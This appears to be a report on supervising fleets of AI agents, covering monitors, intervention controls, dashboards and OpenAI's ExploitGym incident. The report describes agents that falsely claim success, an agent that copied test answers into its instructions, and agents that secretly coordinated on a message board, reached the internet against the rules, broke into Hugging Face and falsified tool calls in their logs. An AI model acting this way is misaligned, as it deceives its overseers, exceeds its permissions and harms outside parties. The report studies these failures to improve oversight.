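When nobody is watching an agent, the operator needs an alert to know when to step in, and the agent's own report is a poor one. *CURA* (2026) examined 64 cases in which computer-use agents wrongly claimed to have completed a task, and in 61 of them the agent acknowledged no obstacle. But the records of failed runs often contained signs of trouble, such as expressions of uncertainty, repeated actions and failed changes of strategy.

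CURA is a monitor that reads these signs from outside the agent and adds them up over time. It uses a method called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which engineers developed to detect gradual faults in manufacturing. In its usual form, the calculation at each step is:

new total = previous total + warning score − allowance

If the result is negative, the total resets to zero. Suppose the allowance is 0.5 and the alarm goes off above 1.2. Warning scores of 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0 would give totals of 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.3, so the alarm would go off at the fourth step. It would take several odd actions in a row, not just one, to trigger it. Such a monitor could detect a pattern like the contact run's failed logins.

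CURA sets its threshold using successful runs, to keep false alarms below a chosen rate. This guarantee should hold only while new runs resemble those used to set the threshold, and it does not cover the share of failures the monitor catches. Some risk was measurable before the agent acted. Given one failed run and one successful run, evidence from the planning stage ranked the failed run as riskier 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

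The monitor would help the organiser with agents that are struggling more than with those that are calmly wrong.

### What each control does

When an operator steps in, the effect depends on how the control works. Each control interrupts the agent at a different point in its loop of proposing an action, carrying it out and recording the result.

| Control | What it does | What the software must save | What it cannot undo |
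|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Holds the next action | The record, the plan, the proposed action, open files and browser pages | An action already under way |
| Stop | Ends the loop and any commands still running | A list of finished and half-finished actions | Any change already made |
| Take over | Lets the operator act in the agent's browser or files | The live session, and a record of what the operator did | The agent's earlier actions |
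| Edit the plan | Replaces steps that the agent has not reached | The plan, with finished steps marked | Finished steps |
| Send a correction | Adds an instruction before the model's next decision | The record, including the new message | Actions taken before the model received the message |
| Return and branch | Starts a second attempt from an earlier step | The record, plan, files and application state at that step | Effects outside the saved environment |

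Conditions can change while an agent is paused. In the venue run, for example, a login may expire or another customer may book the room. The agent should therefore reload the page when it resumes instead of acting on an old screenshot.

Stopping an agent can be difficult because it may have started a program that runs separately. If the software ends only the conversation, that program can keep changing files. The stop control has to end such programs too, then show the operator which jobs they left half done.

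When an operator takes over and then hands back control, the agent may undo the operator's changes. Suppose the organiser changes the date on venue B's booking form from 14 to 15 May. If the software doesn't record this, the agent may change the date back because its last instruction was for the 14th. The agent needs a fresh view of the page and a note that the change was deliberate.

A correction is the easiest control to provide in a chat because it is just another message, but it arrives only when the software next calls the model. If the organiser writes "don't email anyone" while the email tool is running, her message may enter the record just after the email has been sent. A product should make clear whether a message will interrupt the current action or wait for it to finish.

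Operators can redirect the work more precisely by editing the plan. *Plover* (Venkatesan, 2026) reports that people can repair many failures of computer-use agents when the plan stays visible and they can change the part that went wrong. The organiser could replace "use any available price" with "telephone if the current price is missing" and leave the plan for the other venues unchanged. The software must then discard the old step, or the agent may follow both versions.

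### Returning to an earlier step

Sometimes a correction comes too late because the agent has already built on its mistake. The developers Yan and colleagues interviewed disliked both of their usual options, which were to continue and risk spreading the error or to restart and lose good work.

Branching is another option. If the software saved the venue run at every step, the organiser could return to 9.11, just after venue B's price page failed to load, and tell the agent not to use old brochures. The agent would keep its work on venue A and search again for venue B. The first attempt would remain as a separate branch, so she could compare the two.

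AGDebugger, a tool that Will Epperson and colleagues presented in 2025, applies this idea to teams of agents that work by exchanging messages. A developer can edit an earlier message and restart the team from that point, using an overview of the message history to find the right one. In a study with fourteen participants, the researchers identified common strategies for steering the agents and concluded that resetting to an earlier message was important for debugging. They did not test whether an ordinary user with several runs would find the error in time.

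Yan and colleagues built VibeTrace for coding agents. It displays a run as linked steps, including plans, tool calls and code changes. The developer can start a new branch from any earlier step. VibeTrace then turns successful corrections into "skills", written instructions that the agent can use in later tasks.

In a controlled study, people understood runs and diagnosed errors better with VibeTrace than with an ordinary log. In a separate test on a standard set of programming problems, adding the skills, which reuse past corrections, raised the agent's success rate from 65.0% to 68.0% and cut costs by 15.5%. This second result does not show that branching rescues a run in progress.

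The operator still has to choose the right step, and the models in Shen and colleagues' restart experiments rarely did. The organiser might do better by tracing the doubtful price to its source, and a display of linked steps would make that easier.

The software also has to save more than the conversation. At 9.26 the agent wrote three rows to the shared spreadsheet. If the organiser returns the conversation to 9.11 but not the spreadsheet, the agent will have no record of those rows and may add three more. Restoring the whole spreadsheet could be worse, because it might erase a colleague's changes from the same morning. The software should remove only the agent's rows, after checking that nobody has edited them.

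Coding agents' mistakes are easier to prevent or undo, since developers already keep earlier versions of their files and can test changes on a copy. A computer-use agent often works on websites that belong to somebody else. Restoring a screenshot of a shopping page does not cancel an order, and restoring an old login may fail because the website has ended the session.

### When there is no way back

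After some actions, such as sending the email to venue B, the operator can only try to reduce the damage. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, 2026) treats this recovery as a safety problem alongside prevention. A recovery screen should show what happened, who received it and which remedies remain. If the agent has exposed a password, for example, changing the password is more urgent than deleting the message that contained it.

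*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents choose reversible actions when the task allows. For example, they can write drafts, test a change without applying it, or move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them. Payments, deletions, permission changes, password use and messages to outsiders may each need different rules, which designers should set explicitly.

A delay can also give the operator time to stop an action that would otherwise happen immediately. The agent could hold the email to venue B in an outbox for 15 minutes, with a cancel button in the organiser's queue. This would help if she checked the queue every ten minutes. On the morning in the example, she was away for 65 minutes, so the email would have gone out before she saw the button. The software would have to hold an email like this one until she answered.

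## Dashboards for many agents at once

An agent that waits for the organiser's answer before sending an email protects her only if she finds its request. When several agents are running, she needs one screen that lists all the runs and lets her open the work in each. Researchers have built prototypes of such screens, and companies that sell coding agents have added them to their products.

### An office full of agents

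*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source dashboard from ETH Zürich for running several agents at once. Its main screen is a pixel-art office where each agent has a desk. To start a run, the user picks an empty desk, types a task and adds any files the agent needs. Agents on the same task can form a team and share files. If an agent starts its own helpers, called subagents, they appear as smaller figures beside its desk.

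Opening a desk gives the user the agent's task, its files and four views of its trace:

- The activity feed lists events in order. Reasoning, written output, tool requests and tool results each look different, so a reader can skim for one of them.
- The overview is a timeline that shows how long the agent spent on each part of the work.
- The console shows the commands and code that the agent ran.
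- The debug log records each call to the model and how much text it processed.

The contact run's twenty minutes of failed logins should stand out on the timeline as one long stretch. In a chat, the organiser would have to scroll through dozens of similar messages to learn the same thing. The file view lets her preview what the agent has produced with one click, so she could open the conference programme without reading the agent's announcement that it was ready.

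AgentGUI also offers three ways to steer a run. The user can send a message, which interrupts the agent's current turn, or edit the task description, which the agent reads only after the turn ends. Urgent corrections are better sent as messages, because the agent may act before it reads the edited description. The user can also switch the agent to another model partway through, for example to let a stronger one take over a stalled task.

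Each desk runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that keeps the agent away from the user's other files and other agents. The user can save a desk and later restore both its trace and its files. This avoids the mismatch between conversation and files that occurs when software restores only the conversation.

The office gives each agent a fixed place, as old control panels did for each instrument, and a regular user may learn to notice a change at a particular desk. But Zhao and colleagues don't describe any way of ordering the agents by urgency. With 30 desks, the user would have to look around the whole room to find the agent that needed her attention.

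### How quickly people found information

In the user study, eight people each answered questions about two finished runs, one in AgentGUI and one in the Hermes Dashboard, which comes with the open-source agent in the study. In one task, the agent had trained a program to classify medical images. In the other, it had repeatedly revised the instructions for a model that answered medical questions. The runs had lasted between 19 and 40 minutes. The researchers wrote 14 or 15 questions about each, including which files the agent had written, which commands it had run and how it had spent its time. They balanced the order of the interfaces and which runs people saw in each.

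Participants took an average of 90 seconds to answer each question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the Hermes Dashboard. They answered 93% of the questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the Hermes Dashboard. They also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

With only eight participants, these results could be luck. Zhao and colleagues tested this possibility. If the interface made no difference, each person's gap between AgentGUI and the Hermes Dashboard would be equally likely to favour either one, which gives 2⁸, or 256, equally likely patterns. Only 6 of them would produce an average time difference at least as large as the real one (p = 0.023). For questions about how the agent had spent its time, only 2 would. That is the lowest number possible, and it means that all eight people were faster with AgentGUI. The gain in accuracy is less certain because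 one score of 50% pulled down the average for the Hermes Dashboard. The other seven scores average about 84%.

The Hermes Dashboard is also a trace viewer, not a chat window for talking to an agent. It contained the same categories of information as AgentGUI but arranged them differently. For instance, readers had to work out durations from message times in the Hermes Dashboard, while AgentGUI showed them in a chart. The study therefore supports the narrow but useful claim that people save time when a display shows them such information directly. If the organiser had three questions about each of her four runs, saving 55 seconds per question would save her 11 minutes in total.

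The study tested only looking things up, which is one part of supervision. People read finished runs one at a time, and they knew what to look for because the researchers had written the questions.

One of the runs would have been a good test of judgement, because the agent had copied the answers to its practice questions into its instructions, which the task forbade. It scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the final test. A supervisor should have rejected this work, but the published results give accuracy by type of question and do not include how many participants would have rejected it.

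### A manager that counts the files

AgentGUI includes a manager, a language model that audits other agents' work. It breaks a task into criteria, gathers evidence from the trace and the files, and judges each criterion. It then marks the task solved or tells the agent to read the audit report and resume work. The user can request an audit, or the manager can start one at set intervals when a desk is idle and its task is unsolved. These automatic audits would miss the contact run, because an agent that keeps repeating a failed login is not idle.

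Zhao and colleagues tested the manager separately from the user study. An agent had to produce 15 outputs from 98 files of an invented patient's records. They ran the task 50 times with each of four small models. When a run was incomplete, a larger model audited it once and the agent tried to fix the problems.

| Size of the agent's model | Completion before the audit | Completion after it | Share of the shortfall removed |
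|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion parameters | 10% | 26% | 18% |
| 2 billion | 54% | 70% | 35% |
| 4 billion | 44% | 78% | 61% |
| 9 billion | 92% | 98% | 75% |

The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows that the manager helped more capable agents complete a larger share of what they had left undone. The 4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 2-billion one at first, probably because it often tried to save files to paths that its sandbox rejected. Its trace could make the work look finished when files were missing from the folder. The manager could detect this by checking the folder, and the agent could easily fix it.

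Completion is much easier to check than quality. The program that scored the runs checked only that the 15 outputs existed, so a summary with the wrong drug dose would have counted as complete. In the venue run, a similar check would find three rows in the spreadsheet but miss the old price.

The scoring program also triggered each call to the manager. Because the manager saw only incomplete runs, the experiment could not show how often it would send back work that was already good. Zhao and colleagues also don't report a comparison with agents that got a second attempt without the manager, and the second attempt alone might explain part of the improvement. The audits made up less than 1% of all the text that the models processed.

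### Listing goals instead of agents

The organiser wants a venue, a clean contact list, a correct programme and paid invoices, and does not much care which agent does what. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) proposes a dashboard that puts such goals first. A goal is a result the user wants, such as a confirmed flight to San Francisco for under $400. A task is a procedure that may achieve it, such as searching for flights and applying a coupon.

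The user describes the job in ordinary language, and a coordinating agent turns it into a hierarchy of goals that the user can correct before work starts. The coordinator then divides the work among specialised agents. The display shows progress on each goal and hides the agents' steps until the user asks for them.

A separate component, the verifier, checks each goal against conditions that the software wrote at the start. Hard conditions are requirements and soft ones are preferences. It gives a yes-or-no mark for whether the agents have achieved the goal, along with a score:

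score = hard conditions met / all hard conditions + λ × (soft conditions met / all soft conditions)

λ sets how much preferences count. Suppose there are four requirements and two preferences for a dinner venue, and λ is 0.5. A venue that meets every requirement and neither preference scores 1. A venue that meets three requirements and both preferences scores 0.75 + 0.5, or 1.25, even if the requirement it fails is room for 80 people. A queue should therefore sort by the yes-or-no mark first and then by the score.

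The most original part of OrchVis deals with conflicts between goals. In Zhou's example, an outbound flight clashes with an evening show. The display highlights both goals, and the user opens a planning panel that shows the goals above the agents' steps and tool calls. She can compare suggested repairs by their predicted progress, risk and cost. Meanwhile, the coordinator pauses only the work that the conflict affects.

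The organiser would have the same difficulty if the conference programme ended at seven and the dinner began at half past six. Each trace could be free of errors, and she could read both without noticing the clash. A display that compared the results could catch it if both jobs belonged to one hierarchy of goals. Because she started them as separate runs, the software would first have to link them to the same event.

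Because the display folds away the steps, it hides the evidence that would show when the verifier has wrongly marked a goal as achieved. The verifier also relies on a language model to convert text and images into data before it applies its rules, so a misreading by the model can produce a wrong result even when the rules are strict. Zhou's short paper describes a design and plans for user studies, but reports no studies.

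### Agent lists in Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code* presents a list of sessions as a replacement for switching between terminal tabs and trying to remember which ones need attention. The feature is a research preview and may change. According to Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*, the list shows a user's background sessions from all her projects. It leaves out sessions still open in other terminals and does not give subagents their own rows.

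Pinned sessions come first, followed by those with an open pull request (a code change proposed for review), those that need input, those still working, and those that have ended. "Needs input" covers questions, permission requests and other prompts that only the user can answer. The user can rearrange rows or group them by folder instead.

Each row shows a name, a one-line summary and the session's age, counted from its start. The user has to open a preview to see how long the session has been waiting. At 10.05, the venue run's row would show an age of 63 minutes, much like the other three, and the organiser would have to open the preview to learn that the run had been waiting for 38 minutes.

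The preview shows the question, the result or the current status, and the user can reply there. She can also open the whole conversation or follow a link to the pull request. Anthropic says the preview is enough most of the time. That is plausible when the agent asks which of two designs to build, but less so for the email to venue B, where the evidence is an old brochure that the agent opened 13 minutes before it asked.

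OpenAI's *Codex app* shows the desktop app for Codex, the company's coding agent, with a list of projects on one side, the current conversation in the middle and a pane for reviewing changes. According to OpenAI's *Codex app features*, the app notifies the user when a task finishes or needs approval while she is using another program. A sidebar collects the agent's plan, its sources, a summary and the files it has produced. The review pane shows the changed lines of code, and the user can comment on a line or reverse part of an edit. This is a convenient form of state inspection for code, since she reads the change itself rather than a description of it.

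OpenAI's *Automations* describes a separate "Triage" section for scheduled runs. It works like an inbox and shows runs that have findings, so a nightly check that finds nothing does not appear there. The user depends on the agent to recognise a finding, but she can set the inbox to show every run if she doubts the agent's judgement.

These guides describe the app before OpenAI merged it with the ChatGPT desktop app on 9 July 2026, a change that MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026) reported. Codex remains a separate view in the merged app, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*.

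The merger drew complaints. In *Codex CLI and agent sessions flood the desktop app sidebar*, a heavy user wrote on OpenAI's forum that runs started by other agents filled the list of recent conversations, and that a single task could add a dozen or more entries. Another user, in *Codex approval requests should trigger mobile push notifications*, asked for a lasting "Waiting for approval" label in the list because a blocked task was easy to overlook. These are individual complaints that OpenAI has not confirmed, but they illustrate a tradeoff for designers. Giving every subagent a row can bury the user's own runs, while leaving subagents out, as Claude Code does, keeps the list short but makes their work harder to find.

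| Display | What it lists | Order | What it marks for attention | Way to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGUI | Agents at desks, some in teams | Position in the office | Tasks that the manager has not marked solved | Four views of the trace, and the files |
| OrchVis | Goals and their parts | The hierarchy of goals | Conflicts and incomplete goals | Planning panel, then tool calls |
| Claude Code's agent view | Background sessions | Pinned, ready for review, needs input, working, ended | Questions, permission requests and open pull requests | Preview, then the conversation or pull request |
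| Codex app | Conversations, and scheduled runs in an inbox | Grouped by project | Approval requests, finished tasks and runs with findings | Sidebar, changed lines and terminal |

None of these descriptions mentions sorting runs by how soon a mistake will become irreversible. The blog post *Agents Need Supervision Surfaces* comes closer, arguing that a queue should show only what needs judgement and should interrupt people mainly for irreversible, public or security-sensitive actions. A failed formatting check on a draft, for example, should look less urgent than a fault in a live service. The post is a developer's opinion and reports no measurements, but it agrees with the guidance that plants use to set alarm priorities.

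### Six runs and five minutes

To see how such a queue would work, suppose the organiser had started six runs that morning instead of four. The fifth books hotel rooms for guests. The sixth, on her instructions, orders printed copies of the conference programme as soon as the programme run finishes. It is 10.05, and she has five minutes before a call that will last until 10.40.

| Run | Status | Last verified progress | Pending decision | Can she undo it? | Waiting |
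|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | Finished | 9.50: printer has the programme file | Keep or postpone the order | Only until printing starts at 10.30 | 15 min |
| Venues | Waiting | 9.26: three rows in the spreadsheet | Whether to email venue B | No, once sent | 38 min |
| Contacts | Working | 9.45: 140 of 300 records changed | None | Yes, from a saved copy | – |
| Hotel rooms | Waiting | 9.45: hotel is holding 20 rooms until noon | Whether to pay the deposit | No refund | 20 min |
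| Programme | Finished | 9.40: each speaker appears once; slots not checked | Accept or correct | Yes, except printed copies | 25 min |
| Invoices | Finished | 9.38: totals balance | Accept or correct | Yes | 27 min |

"Last verified progress" is the latest fact that software has confirmed by checking a file, page or account. For example, the contact agent may have sent a message a few seconds ago, but the contact list hasn't changed since 9.45.

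The organiser should open the printing run first, although it has finished and is not asking her for anything. Nobody has checked the speakers' slots, and after 10.30 any mistake in them will be on paper. She can work out how long each decision can wait:

latest start = deadline − time needed

Postponing the print order takes about a minute, so she could normally start as late as 10.29. But she will be on a call then, so she must start by 10.09. Paying the hotel deposit takes perhaps five minutes and can wait until 11.55.

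She can make this choice without knowing that two speakers are in the wrong slots, because it is enough to know that the document is unchecked and the point of no return is approaching. She also doesn't need to review the programme before her call, since postponing the order keeps that decision open.

This leaves her four minutes, enough for the venue run. She can tell the agent to ask for the current price first, and it can work on that while she is on the call. If she had started with a full review of the programme, she would have run out of time, and five other runs would have made no progress.

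Simpler rules would have put another run at the top. Sorting by waiting time would have put the venues run first, and sorting by visible trouble would have put the contact run first because of its failed logins. If the list put finished sessions at the bottom, as Claude Code's does by default when there is no pull request, the printing run would have been among the last she looked at.

The better ordering of the queue depends on information that somebody has to supply. The 10.30 deadline may appear only on the printer's confirmation page, where the software has to find it. If it cannot, the row should show "deadline unknown", and the queue should treat the order as one she may be unable to cancel. A blank field would suggest that she has plenty of time.

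### Inspecting what the runs have changed together

A queue with one row for each run can also hide how the runs depend on one another. Suppose the hotel agent counted the guests in the contact list at 9.20, before the contact agent had removed the duplicates. Twenty rooms may then be too many. The hotel agent read the list correctly, and the contact agent was right to remove duplicates, so neither trace contains the mistake. The organiser could find it with a second list, arranged by what the agents have read or changed. The entry for the contact list would show that one run read it before another changed it.

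After her call, she should therefore deal with the contact run before she pays for the rooms. The queue shows the noon deadline, but only the second list shows that the number of rooms needs checking.

Coding tools avoid some collisions by giving agents separate copies of a project, called worktrees. Codex users can choose a worktree when they start a conversation, and Claude Code normally moves a background session into one before the agent edits files. Two agents can then change the same file without overwriting each other's work. Somebody still has to combine the copies, though, and two changes that each pass their tests can fail when combined.

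Separate copies are also of little use for work outside the project's files. Only one hotel is holding the 20 rooms, and a private copy of its booking page would not show the organiser the hotel's current record of her booking. The dashboard has to read that record and show when it last did so. A status that was right at 9.45 may be wrong by 10.40, particularly if a colleague has phoned the hotel since.

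### Objections to dashboards

Nobody involved with these four displays has shown that people supervise agents better with them than with a chat window. Zhao and colleagues did not test AgentGUI with people steering several live agents, and say such experiments are still needed. Zhou reports no user study, and the guides from Anthropic and OpenAI explain features but report no test of this kind. A fair test would give people the same set of live runs in either a dashboard or separate chats, plant some errors, and count how many errors people corrected before any harm was done. Measuring how quickly people find the waiting run would favour the dashboard almost by definition.

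Summaries are another weakness, because a short row leaves out most of a run. In Claude Code, a small model writes the one-line summaries, and between its updates the row shows text from the session's output. If an agent wrongly reports that it has placed all 24 speakers, an accurate summary of its report will repeat the claim. A better summary of the conversation would not reveal the error, which is in the programme. The rows can also give false confidence, as the ticks seem to have done in the Magentic-UI prototype.

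Dashboard rows, like permission requests, are more trustworthy if they come from records the agent did not write. For example, "Printer received file at 9.50" can come from the printer's system, and "totals balance" can come from a calculation.

Colour can mislead even when the wording is careful. On Anthropic's list, a green icon means that a task finished successfully, while a green pull request number means that automated checks passed and no review is blocking the change. The definition of the green icon doesn't mention any checks, but a user who sees both all day may come to treat them alike. In AgentGUI, a "solved" mark depends on the manager's judgement, and the published experiment tested that judgement only on runs already known to be incomplete.

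A display could keep finished runs in a neutral colour until somebody accepts them, so the organiser would see that the programme, the invoices and the print order all still need review. But a company with hundreds of finished runs would have a long list of neutral rows and no guide to which to open. *Agents Need Supervision Surfaces* suggests asking which results have proof and which have only prose, and this would be a sensible way to divide them. A run whose totals balance could rank lower for review than a run with only the agent's word that it succeeded.

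Finally, a dashboard takes time to learn, while most people can already use a chat. Participants in the AgentGUI study had five minutes to explore each interface, and the quiz told them where to find the relevant information. A new user at work may not get that time or guidance. Claude Code's list has six session states, three icon shapes, four colours for pull requests, and keyboard shortcuts for navigation.

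By a rough calculation, a dashboard is worth learning for people who supervise agents often. If learning it takes an hour and it saves 55 seconds per question, as AgentGUI did, the user recovers the hour after about 65 questions. A developer who supervises ten sessions a day could reach that number within a week. The organiser, who asks three questions about each of four runs, would need between five and six mornings. If she runs agents only before her annual conference, she will have forgotten the icons by the next one, so she would be better off with a plain table like the one above, with clearly labelled columns.

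## What went unseen when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The organiser's six runs fit in one table, and she could read every trace if she had enough time. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone on its own task, but some of them found a way to communicate and to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

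Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August, OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote the second with a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigation covered what the agents did and why, but not OpenAI's safeguards or response, so nearly everything known about which staff saw which warning comes from OpenAI.

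### The warnings and who saw them

| Date | Signal | Who saw it, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent uses an improvised message board, and agents reach the internet against the rules | An internal team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what the activity meant |
| 27 June | A security alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and a message board; on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
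| 4–5 July | An internal software service fails, and an alert follows | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access, and rebuilt the service; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by AI agents | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | A security alert about unusual use of internal accounts | Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
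| 20 July | Hugging Face login details turn up among files the agents had stored | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. It uses a language model to sort security alerts, and according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the connection between several signals revealed the break-in. On 16 July the company still did not know which model the attacker was using.

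OpenAI's alert on 19 July was about agent activity on its own systems that was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating, responders found the login details and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. The companies needed both sets of records to connect the attack Hugging Face knew about with the misbehaviour OpenAI had found.

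Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The events of 27 June support Axios' conclusion, because responders had already connected the scanning with the message board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge did not know the board existed when the service failed a week later. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the board, and by 8 July the agents had made another.

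### 583 hours of messages

METR found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Suppose a supervisor had read the whole board at 30 seconds an item:

70,000 items × 30 seconds = 2,100,000 seconds, or about 583 hours

At 30 seconds per item, one person would need 73 eight-hour days to review all the items. The 30 seconds is an assumption and is probably too low, because about 6,000 of the items were files and many of the messages were long strings of capital letters and invented names, which the investigators found hard to interpret without the surrounding events.

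Reading the board live would have been no easier. Over the roughly 125 hours it was active, an average of 560 items arrived each hour. A person who spends 30 seconds on each item can read 120 an hour, so keeping up would have taken five people reading around the clock. The rate was higher on 11 July, the busiest day.

Software can reduce this load by grouping items. The agents had split their files into hundreds or thousands of pieces, so the raw record of the board had about 1.2 million entries. At 30 seconds each, those would take 10,000 hours. Reassembling the files cuts that to 583 hours, which is still far too much for a shift.

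The agents' own transcripts were longer. METR had about 1,300 of them, often many millions of tokens each. (A token is a piece of text, averaging about three-quarters of an English word.) Even a transcript of one million tokens would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute, and 1,300 of that length would take more than 30 years of full-time work. OpenAI had picked most of these transcripts by searching for traces of the message board. Before anyone knew about the board, a reader would have had to start with tens of thousands of transcripts.

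METR therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made the kinds of mistakes found in other tests of automated trace reading. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR thinks that a person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available.

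### What a single transcript leaves out

Suppose the organiser's venue agent writes a note in a spare column of the shared spreadsheet, asking for a list of local prices. The hotel agent reads the note and answers it. Each run's trace contains one odd entry among hundreds. The organiser would have to line up the two traces by time to see that the agents were working together.

The chains in ExploitGym were much longer. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of the work on. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that began with this coordinator. Someone reading only one of those nine transcripts would see a request from an unfamiliar name. The investigators traced messages from the agents that wrote them to the agents that read them, and so discovered how far the coordinator's assignments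 had spread.

Some failures could also be understood only by looking at several runs together. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task, because the result might help the rest of the group. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take part. On a dashboard with one row per run, such an agent's run would look like an ordinary crash, because the reason it failed was in another agent's messages.

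Even the order of events was hard to establish, because the transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR had to estimate when each action happened. A product that displays patterns across runs would need a common clock and a record of which runs wrote and read each shared item.

Reading across runs also affected the explanation of the attack. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many already had an answer to submit but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject it because of how they had found it.

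A single transcript could still have revealed that the agents were communicating. When one agent found the board, it wrote, "There is a shared message board". OpenAI had meant these agents to work in isolation, so that sentence alone justified an alarm. Suppose there were 30,000 agents, of which 1,200, or 4%, used the board. A random sample of 50 transcripts would have had an 87% chance of including at least one from an agent that used it. A person might still miss the sentence in 50 hours of text, but a search or a model could look for it. Understanding the group's size and organisation, however, required a view across runs.

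The traces were not fully reliable either. METR found that agents had falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, so the record did not match what they had run. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests, though it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different runs or different logs. The falsified calls are one more reason to use records that agents cannot write to, such as the network's own log of connections.

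### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had already started to change its monitoring because of problems with another model, which its staff were using for very long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) explains that each action in a run can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI had paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the entire run so far. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who inspects the session and decides whether to continue. OpenAI also made long sessions easier to inspect.

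OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low in severity. It did not publish counts or a false-alarm rate, although it says it has been adjusting the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

These safeguards were not running during ExploitGym. OpenAI said on 21 July that it had left them off because the test was meant to measure the models' full ability to attack software. The monitor also follows only one session at a time. Had it been running, it might have caught an agent posting to a forbidden message board, but OpenAI does not describe it as comparing sessions.

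The August report goes further:

| Weakness before or during the incident | Change | Status in August |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of agents' reasoning concentrated on internal coding, not research tests | Monitor all work in which a model uses tools | Expanding |
| On-call staff could let a suspicious test continue | Pause the activity unless staff can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | Expected of the teams that receive severe alerts |
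| Responders had to find and stop the affected runs | Stop every run of a given test, agent or type of work together | In development |
| Warnings did not reach the people who needed them | Set rules for who must be told and who can order a pause | In development |

The second change matters most for an operator because it reverses the default. The test on 27 June continued because nobody decided to stop it, whereas under the new rule doubt is a reason to pause. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert. It plans to add unauthorised coordination between agents or runs to the behaviours that staff must escalate, but it does not describe a display that would show it to them.

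OpenAI aims to send a notification within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. With another 30 minutes to decide, staff would pause a suspicious test about an hour after the monitor flagged it. In July the agents took nearly 13 hours to get from their first foothold at Hugging Face to broad control of several groups of servers. A pause an hour after a flag would therefore have come early enough to make a difference.

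OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Nobody outside the company has tested this claim. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also says that the company used hindsight from the incident to improve how well its monitors detect this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, detecting the same incident would be weak evidence that it could catch a different one.

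### Would a better display have helped?

Neither report describes the screens OpenAI's responders were using, so we can only infer whether a better display would have helped. The best argument that it would have is that the three early warnings, the forbidden messages in May, the scanning in June and the outage in July, all involved the same kind of internal service, but the people responding to the outage lacked the earlier history. A list of incidents grouped by shared service, like the organiser's list of what her runs have read or changed, would have made the connection easier to see.

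A display could also have shown whether the test was obeying a simple rule, that isolated agents should exchange no messages. Within a few hours of the first message on the July board, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand. An ecological display of the kind Vicente and Rasmussen proposed would make such a violation obvious, if someone had found a way to measure it. A counter built for the earlier board might have stayed at zero, because the July board worked differently. It would have been safer to count everything that agents wrote to a service they needed only for downloads.

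Task difficulty was another clue. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Marking runs that had been stuck on one of them for a long time would have shown a supervisor where to look first, though this measure is much easier to choose now than it would have been in June.

Other causes had little to do with displays. The barriers around the test failed, and staffing may have mattered too. OpenAI's security alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, as did the first two days of the attack, but neither report gives the number of people on duty. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

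The failure to stop the test after the 27 June alert is the hardest to blame on a display, because the responders knew which test the scanning came from and that its agents were using a message board. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the test continue. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so scanning a network may have looked like part of the task. A rule to stop the test after any contact between isolated agents would have required the staff to end it that day, based on what they already knew.
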